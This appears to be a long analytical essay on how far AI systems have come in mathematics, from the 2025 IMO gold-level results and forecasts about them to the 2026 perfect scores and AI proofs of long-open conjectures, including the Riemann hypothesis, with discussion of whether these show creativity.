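Besides finding the pattern, contestants must prove that nothing better exists. *Formalization of IMO 2025 P6 (the Matilda problem)* (lean-tom, 2026) proves this with the Erdős–Szekeres theorem. Listing the column of each row's gap from top to bottom gives 2025 different numbers. The theorem implies that this list contains a rising sequence and a falling sequence whose lengths multiply to at least 2025. Those lengths must add up to at least 90, which accounts for the 2·45 in the answer.

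The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that only 6 of the 630 contestants got full marks on P6, and only 55 others got any points. Burnham inferred from MathArena's marks that no LLM had found even the right number. In one failed attempt, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 4048 and tried to prove it by assuming that each tile lies entirely to the left or right of the gaps. The middle tile in the small example breaks this assumption because it is to the left of the gap in the second row and to the right of the gap in the third.

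### Scoring the forecasts

In Epoch AI's July 2025 essay *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, Burnham gave a 60% chance that an LLM would solve three problems and a 5% chance that one would solve P3 or P6 or find a creative solution. Two LLMs each solved five problems, including P3.

In his first reaction, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, he said he was "pretty happy" with his predictions, though he had not expected LLMs to improve at proofs so soon. He also noted that more than 15% of contestants had solved P3, a higher share than for any P3 in the previous ten years. This is a good excuse, since he had meant P3 to stand for a hard problem and the 2025 one was not hard.

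But 5% was still too low. A commenter on *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025) put the chance of such an easy P3 at 8%. Deep Think had already solved a USAMO problem with a higher difficulty rating, so an LLM would probably have solved an easy P3 if one came up. That possibility alone accounts for most or all of the 5%, leaving almost nothing for the chance that an LLM would show creativity or solve a truly hard problem.

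The two AlphaProof forecasts can't be scored, because Google announced no result for AlphaProof in 2025. Luong and Lockhart write only that work on it was continuing. The closest substitute is a model from Harmonic, which writes formal proofs as AlphaProof does and solved the same five problems. Burnham had expected a formal system to win gold if the exam had at most one hard combinatorics problem, and this exam had one. He added that Harmonic was unlucky too, because none of its five problems was as hard as the one rated 40 that AlphaProof had solved in 2024. For the same reason, he would not conclude that LLMs had caught up with AlphaProof.

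### Were the models already this good?

Burnham's verdict depends on the claim that the five solved problems were within reach before July. MathArena's results show that Chen's ratings are poor evidence for this. The table gives the average points out of 7 for the two best models MathArena tested.

| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOHS rating | 5 | 20 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 50 | |
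| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 0 | 13.3 |
| GPT-5 (released after the contest) | 2.3 | 0 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 0 | 16.0 |

The easiest problem for humans was among the hardest for the models. Gemini did best on P3, the second hardest by Chen's rating, and got almost nothing on P1. It finished 21.7 points behind the experimental models that reached gold level, and 13 of those points came from P1 and P2. Chen rated both problems easier than P3, but the experimental models solved them and no public model had done so in MathArena's test.

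Burnham knew that no public model had solved P1, but he thought more computation would close the gap. The best evidence for this comes from *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025), which used Gemini 2.5 Pro without further training. Huang and Yang had noticed that the model almost always used up its limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens before finishing an IMO problem. So they had it write a draft, gave it a second budget to improve the draft, and then prompted it to act as a strict grader and list every error or gap. The model revised its proof in response, and the cycle repeated. The program accepted a proof only if it passed the check five times.

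Huang and Yang report that this produced correct proofs of P1 to P5, first with Gemini and later with Grok 4 and GPT-5. Their first version gave Gemini hints to use induction on P1 and coordinate geometry on P2. The P1 hint was substantial, since deleting one line at a time is an induction. They later removed both hints and still got proofs, but used more compute.

Burnham cautioned in August that nobody had independently verified the result. Tao's warning also applies, because Huang and Yang reran the procedure until it produced a solution. But MathArena tested their program on a 2025 competition for university students, held after they had released the code. It scored 94.5%, which would have ranked third among 434 contestants, while Gemini alone scored 57.7% and would have ranked 92nd.

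This mostly supports Burnham. If a public model could reach gold with better prompting and more computation, the medals were not a sign of a new kind of reasoning. However, Huang and Yang published their result only after OpenAI and Google had announced theirs. Before the contest, many people did not believe any AI would win gold. A commenter on *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* recalled that one prediction market had stood at about 40%.

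### The case that the method was the news

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* argues that how the models won gold mattered more than their scores. Unlike AlphaProof a year earlier, they worked from the official problem statements and finished within the students' time limit. Brown said that OpenAI's model was not built for the IMO and that it could think for hours, compared with seconds for the company's first reasoning model. If general-purpose training produced these proofs, it might also bring gains in many other fields.

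But OpenAI offered little evidence of this generality. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen any. Brown also said that the work had involved collecting and training on high-quality mathematical data, so training on similar problems may explain much of the model's success. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called the proofs "genuinely creative", but the solutions to P1 and P3 don't support that description.

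The ability spread quickly. In Epoch AI's *Daniel Litt AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt tells Burnham that basically every frontier model got gold on the last IMO. The result therefore probably didn't depend on one company's secret, but this doesn't show how far the skill extends beyond mathematics.

### Reliability

Burnham conceded that it was a real accomplishment for all five proofs to be free of logical gaps when each model could submit only one solution per problem. He found this interesting because no program can check a proof written in ordinary language, although experts agree closely on what makes one valid. If LLMs can learn such a standard, they might become reliable in other fields where people can recognise good work but can't write a test for it.

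A model may make many private attempts before submitting one, but choosing the right one without an answer key also tests judgement. MathArena's grader noticed that some of the proofs Gemini and the other models discarded read more smoothly than the ones they selected but contained more factual errors. Wei said that OpenAI's model "knew" it had no correct solution to P6, and it submitted none. Burnham thought this plausible, since LLMs are decent judges of competition proofs. Earlier in the year, public models had almost always claimed success on the USAMO.

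One commenter on *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* objected that proofs are not hard to verify, because in principle anyone can translate a proof into a formal language for a computer to check. Training might therefore have taught the model something like an internal proof-checker, the commenter argued, which would not help with tasks such as acting sensibly in the real world. Another commenter replied that Brown meant only that proofs are much harder to verify than numerical answers, since they run to several pages and take experts a long time to grade.

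The reply is right about the practical difficulty. lean-tom's formal proof of P6 runs to about 4,700 lines and appeared seven months after the contest. lean-tom knew of no earlier complete Lean proof. But the objection still limits how far Burnham's point extends, because mathematicians nearly always end up agreeing on whether a proof is valid, while in many of the fields where reliable AI would be most useful, experts can disagree for years about what a good answer is.

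## The search for creative problem-solving after the medals

The 2025 contest left Burnham's main question open, because no AI system solved the one problem that demanded creativity. In October 2025 his group, Epoch AI, returned to the question with two older problems. *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* covers the publicly released version of Deep Think, a variant of the one that reached gold. Google commissioned the evaluation, but Epoch kept editorial control and published several unflattering findings.

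By Google's own count, the public version of Deep Think scored 61% on the 2025 IMO, enough for bronze. Epoch found this uninformative because five of the six problems were too easy to test much. It therefore gave the model P5 and P6 from the 2024 IMO, ten times each, and the model failed every attempt.

### The snail problem

In P5, Turbo the snail needs three attempts to be sure of crossing a grid with one hidden monster in every row except the first and last, and at most one in each column.

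Two attempts are not enough. The first cell Turbo enters in the second row may hold that row's monster, which ends his first attempt. On his second attempt he has to avoid that cell, so he enters the third row in a different column, and the first cell he enters there may hold a monster too.

Three attempts are enough. Turbo uses the first to find the monster in the second row, and unless it is at the edge of the grid, he can get past it on one side or the other. If it is at the edge, say in the first column, he follows a staircase path on his second attempt. He enters the second row in the second column, then alternates steps right and down towards the opposite corner.

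He gets across unless he meets a monster, in which case he knows that every other cell in its row is safe. On his third attempt he follows the staircase to the row above the monster, steps down one column early so that he lands to the monster's left, and walks left to the first column. That column's only monster is in the second row, so he can go down it safely.

The staircase works because it helps Turbo even when it fails. Deep Think never found an attempt like this. In four of its ten tries, it gave the correct answer, 3, but with worthless reasoning. It sent Turbo straight down two adjacent columns, then tried to prove that some third attempt must succeed without saying what that attempt was. If the monsters lie along one long diagonal, those first two attempts don't guarantee a third that works.

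In four other tries, Deep Think answered 2022. Its strategy was for Turbo to go down the 2021 middle columns one at a time and then win on his next attempt. This can be made to work, but it saves only one attempt over trying every column. The model identified the diagonal arrangement as important but did not find that Turbo could exploit it.

AlphaProof had solved P6, a problem about functions, by checking cases. Deep Think worked on it more like a human. It proved some of the standard facts but got stuck when standard techniques were no longer enough, and it often cited theorems that don't exist. Nine of its ten answers were wrong. The tenth gave the right number and a valid example but didn't prove that no larger number was possible.

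### What ten failures can show

Both problems were public before Deep Think's training data ended, so the model might have recalled a correct proof from memory. Its failures are more informative than successes would have been, because the model failed despite this possible advantage. The four unsupported answers of 3 may even have come from memory, since 3 is an unlikely guess for a grid with 2023 columns.

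A model that fails a problem ten times might still be able to solve it occasionally. If it solves a problem in a fraction *p* of its tries, it will fail ten times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 26%, so the failures rule out a success rate above about 26% on each problem, at 95% confidence.

A model with a 10% success rate would fail all ten tries about a third of the time, but it would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 32 tries. The gold-level Deep Think explored many solutions in parallel, so the public version's failures are weak evidence of what Google could have achieved with more computation.

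To look for a lack of creativity in a larger sample, Epoch AI also ran Deep Think on FrontierMath, its own collection of 350 short-answer problems that range from advanced undergraduate to research level. The model scored a record 29% on all but the hardest 50 problems. The problems' authors had rated each one from 1 to 5 for how much background knowledge, precision and creativity it needed.

The correlation between Deep Think's success on a problem and the problem's creativity rating was only −0.09, compared with −0.22 for background knowledge and −0.24 for precision. This suggests that creativity was not the main obstacle. Epoch's explanation is that knowledge can partly replace creativity, because someone who has read more has less to invent. One contributor believed a formula he needed appeared nowhere in the literature, until an AI model found it in slides he had written and forgotten.

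Any test of creativity, including Burnham's, has a weakness. A machine may be able to solve a problem from memory even if writing that problem took an original idea. The snail problem is a better test than most because its author came up with it while playing around during an exam, not by developing an existing topic.

### Perfect scores in 2026

In July 2026, a year after the first gold-level results by AI systems, AFP reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and RedNote, had announced perfect scores of 42 for their systems at that year's IMO. The companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit their proofs within a time limit. RedNote said that the rules forbade human help and that the IMO's organisers marked the proofs. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

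Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 gives more detail about a third, unofficial perfect score. Opus 5 had no tools and wrote four proofs for each problem. A panel of three AI models, two of them Anthropic's, accepted all 24. Human experts then marked one proof per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each 7 out of 7. The model's knowledge cutoff was May 2026, two months before the contest, so it could not have memorised the solutions.

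The arithmetic that limits what ten failures can show also applies to successes. If the panel was right about all 24 proofs, Opus 5's average success rate on these problems was at least about 88%, at 95% confidence.

Burnham had advised people to ask which problems an AI solved and how. A perfect score shows which. The models solved P3 and P6, the step he had thought might come "next year". Students seem to have found the 2026 paper harder overall than the 2025 paper, since the gold cutoff fell from 35 to 29. But its hardest problem was slightly easier than P6 of 2025, since at least seven students solved every problem in 2026 and six solved that P6.

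The scores don't show how the models solved the problems. A correct proof earns 7 points whether it depends on a new idea or on pages of algebra. To count the result as evidence of creativity, Burnham would need to find a problem on the exam like the one about Turbo the snail, and an insightful proof of it from a model. Giving newer models the Turbo problem would not settle the question either, because its solution has been online since 2024.

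Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) had already argued in May that the usual way of testing reasoning was obsolete. It relied on text-only problems that were easy to grade, took a few hours, and were still solved better by human experts than by AI. The essay recommended giving up at least one of these features, for example by entering AI work in contests that people already judge, as at the 2025 IMO, or by setting problems that no human had solved.

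### Problems without a known solution

Epoch took the last option itself with a new benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems. No model can have memorised the solution to an open problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes the pilot, which had 14 problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. A computer program can check any proposed solution.

One problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular pattern of symmetries, the Mathieu group M₂₃. Checking a candidate is quick, but no known search method can find one that works. The mathematicians who contributed the problems rated their importance, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". They also guessed how long the best-placed person would need for an even chance of success, from a few weeks to ten years. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve easier versions with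 known answers, but they showed little promise on the open problems. Sometimes they identified a problem as open and stopped trying.

Like Burnham before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI said in advance which successes it would discount. It would give an AI less credit if a human supplied the main concept, if an overlooked paper already contained most of the solution, or if a supercomputer found the answer by search. Its standard is more generous than Burnham's in 2025, since it would not discount a solution that adapted known results in new ways, because much mathematical research does this.

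A fixed list also shows how often AI fails, which companies' announcements usually don't. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that nobody had made progress on for at least a decade, and said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May OpenAI published a counterexample, the most important result of the first half of the year. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, human researchers adapted the counterexample's main technique within a week to disprove another major conjecture.

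Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* called such results highly significant, but judged in July that even the most impressive had applied known techniques. In August, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reported the impression that mathematicians considered all of AI's insights to be of a sort that humans "can and do regularly come up with". The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company's next model, Astra, "isn't building new branches of mathematics".

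Everyone can miss an idea even when it is of a familiar kind. Physics World describes an LLM's solution to an Erdős problem that people had failed to solve for 60 years. They had started from Erdős's own framing in terms of probability, but the LLM took a different route and reached a proof in less than a page. The proof reminded the mathematician Jared Lichtman of "The Book", in which Erdős imagined God keeping the most elegant proofs. The LLM did not grind out this solution, and it is hard to see why Burnham would deny that it was creative, even though it did not require a kind of thinking that humans lack.

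### Hard problems and new ideas

The results of October and November 2026 were far bigger and showed that a problem's difficulty is a poor guide to how original its solution must be. The clearest example is the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, one of more than 370 results that OpenAI released on October 6.

The Riemann hypothesis says that certain zeros of the zeta function, which determine how the prime numbers are distributed, all lie on one line. Mathematicians had long known that these zeros are less than 1/2 away from the line. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis says that they stay within some smaller fixed distance. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI had brought this distance down to 3/8.

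According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had expected a proof of the hypothesis to need new concepts, but the AI's proof needed none. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

Burnham's definition of creativity applies where known techniques are not enough. Here the experts believed they were not enough, and the proof showed that the experts were wrong. So nobody can reliably apply the definition until a problem has a solution that people understand. Burnham had also expected a model that only recombines known techniques to be useful just where those techniques are enough. That may be true, but they are evidently enough for much more than mathematicians thought.

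Later in October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula of a certain form can be true. A formula with *n* variables has 2ⁿ combinations of true and false to try. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm needs at least 2 to the power *cn* steps, for some fixed *c* above zero. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that with the new algorithm, the multiplier of *n* in the exponent shrinks very slowly towards zero as *n* grows. The algorithm gives no new results for other famous problems such as the travelling salesman.

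Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days. Specialists could evidently understand the main idea quickly, although following an idea is much easier than finding it. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), on a site that labels papers by how well people understand them, where it was labeled "some parts".

The best candidate for a new idea is OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, also from October 6. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. Proofs in this area rely on codes, which are redundant ways of writing down a solution so that a few spot checks reveal an error. Aaronson, in *Shtetl-Optimized*, quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years working towards a proof. She called OpenAI's proof "alien craziness" and said it "invents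 a completely new bizarre code", unlike either of the two usual codes.

Moshkovitz gave her first impression on the night of the release. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and she still suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist. But if her first impression is right, the system invented something new where the familiar tools had failed, which is what Burnham meant by creativity. He had expected proofs unlike any human's to be ugly far more often than inspired, and this one may be both ugly and inspired.

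The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis is the hardest to judge. In August, Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that the Lean community certified it within a day. Alpöge also tried to produce a readable version. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that this version passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

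The theorem is therefore true, but as Kevin Buzzard put it, "we don't even know why". The proof could be an enormous grind, like AlphaProof's 2024 proof of P6. But its length doesn't establish that, because AlphaProof's code for P2 that year was also very ugly and still contained a good idea.

The mathematician Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that this may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment. The comparison is apt in a way Yates may not have intended, since Burnham had wondered whether Move 37 relied more on brute force than its admirers realised.

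The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must give people insight and understanding, so this one should not be called a proof. That goes too far, because the Lean check establishes that the theorem is true, and other mathematicians can now rely on it. But they are right that the proof lacks valuable insight and understanding, which Burnham would need to say whether it was creative.

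Terence Tao had argued before the announcement that mathematicians should give less credit for proving a result first and more for digesting proofs, until each result has "its right proof rather than its first proof". That work has barely begun for the Riemann hypothesis. On December 4, Forshaw (2026) reported in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that mathematicians were still trying to make sense of the proof.
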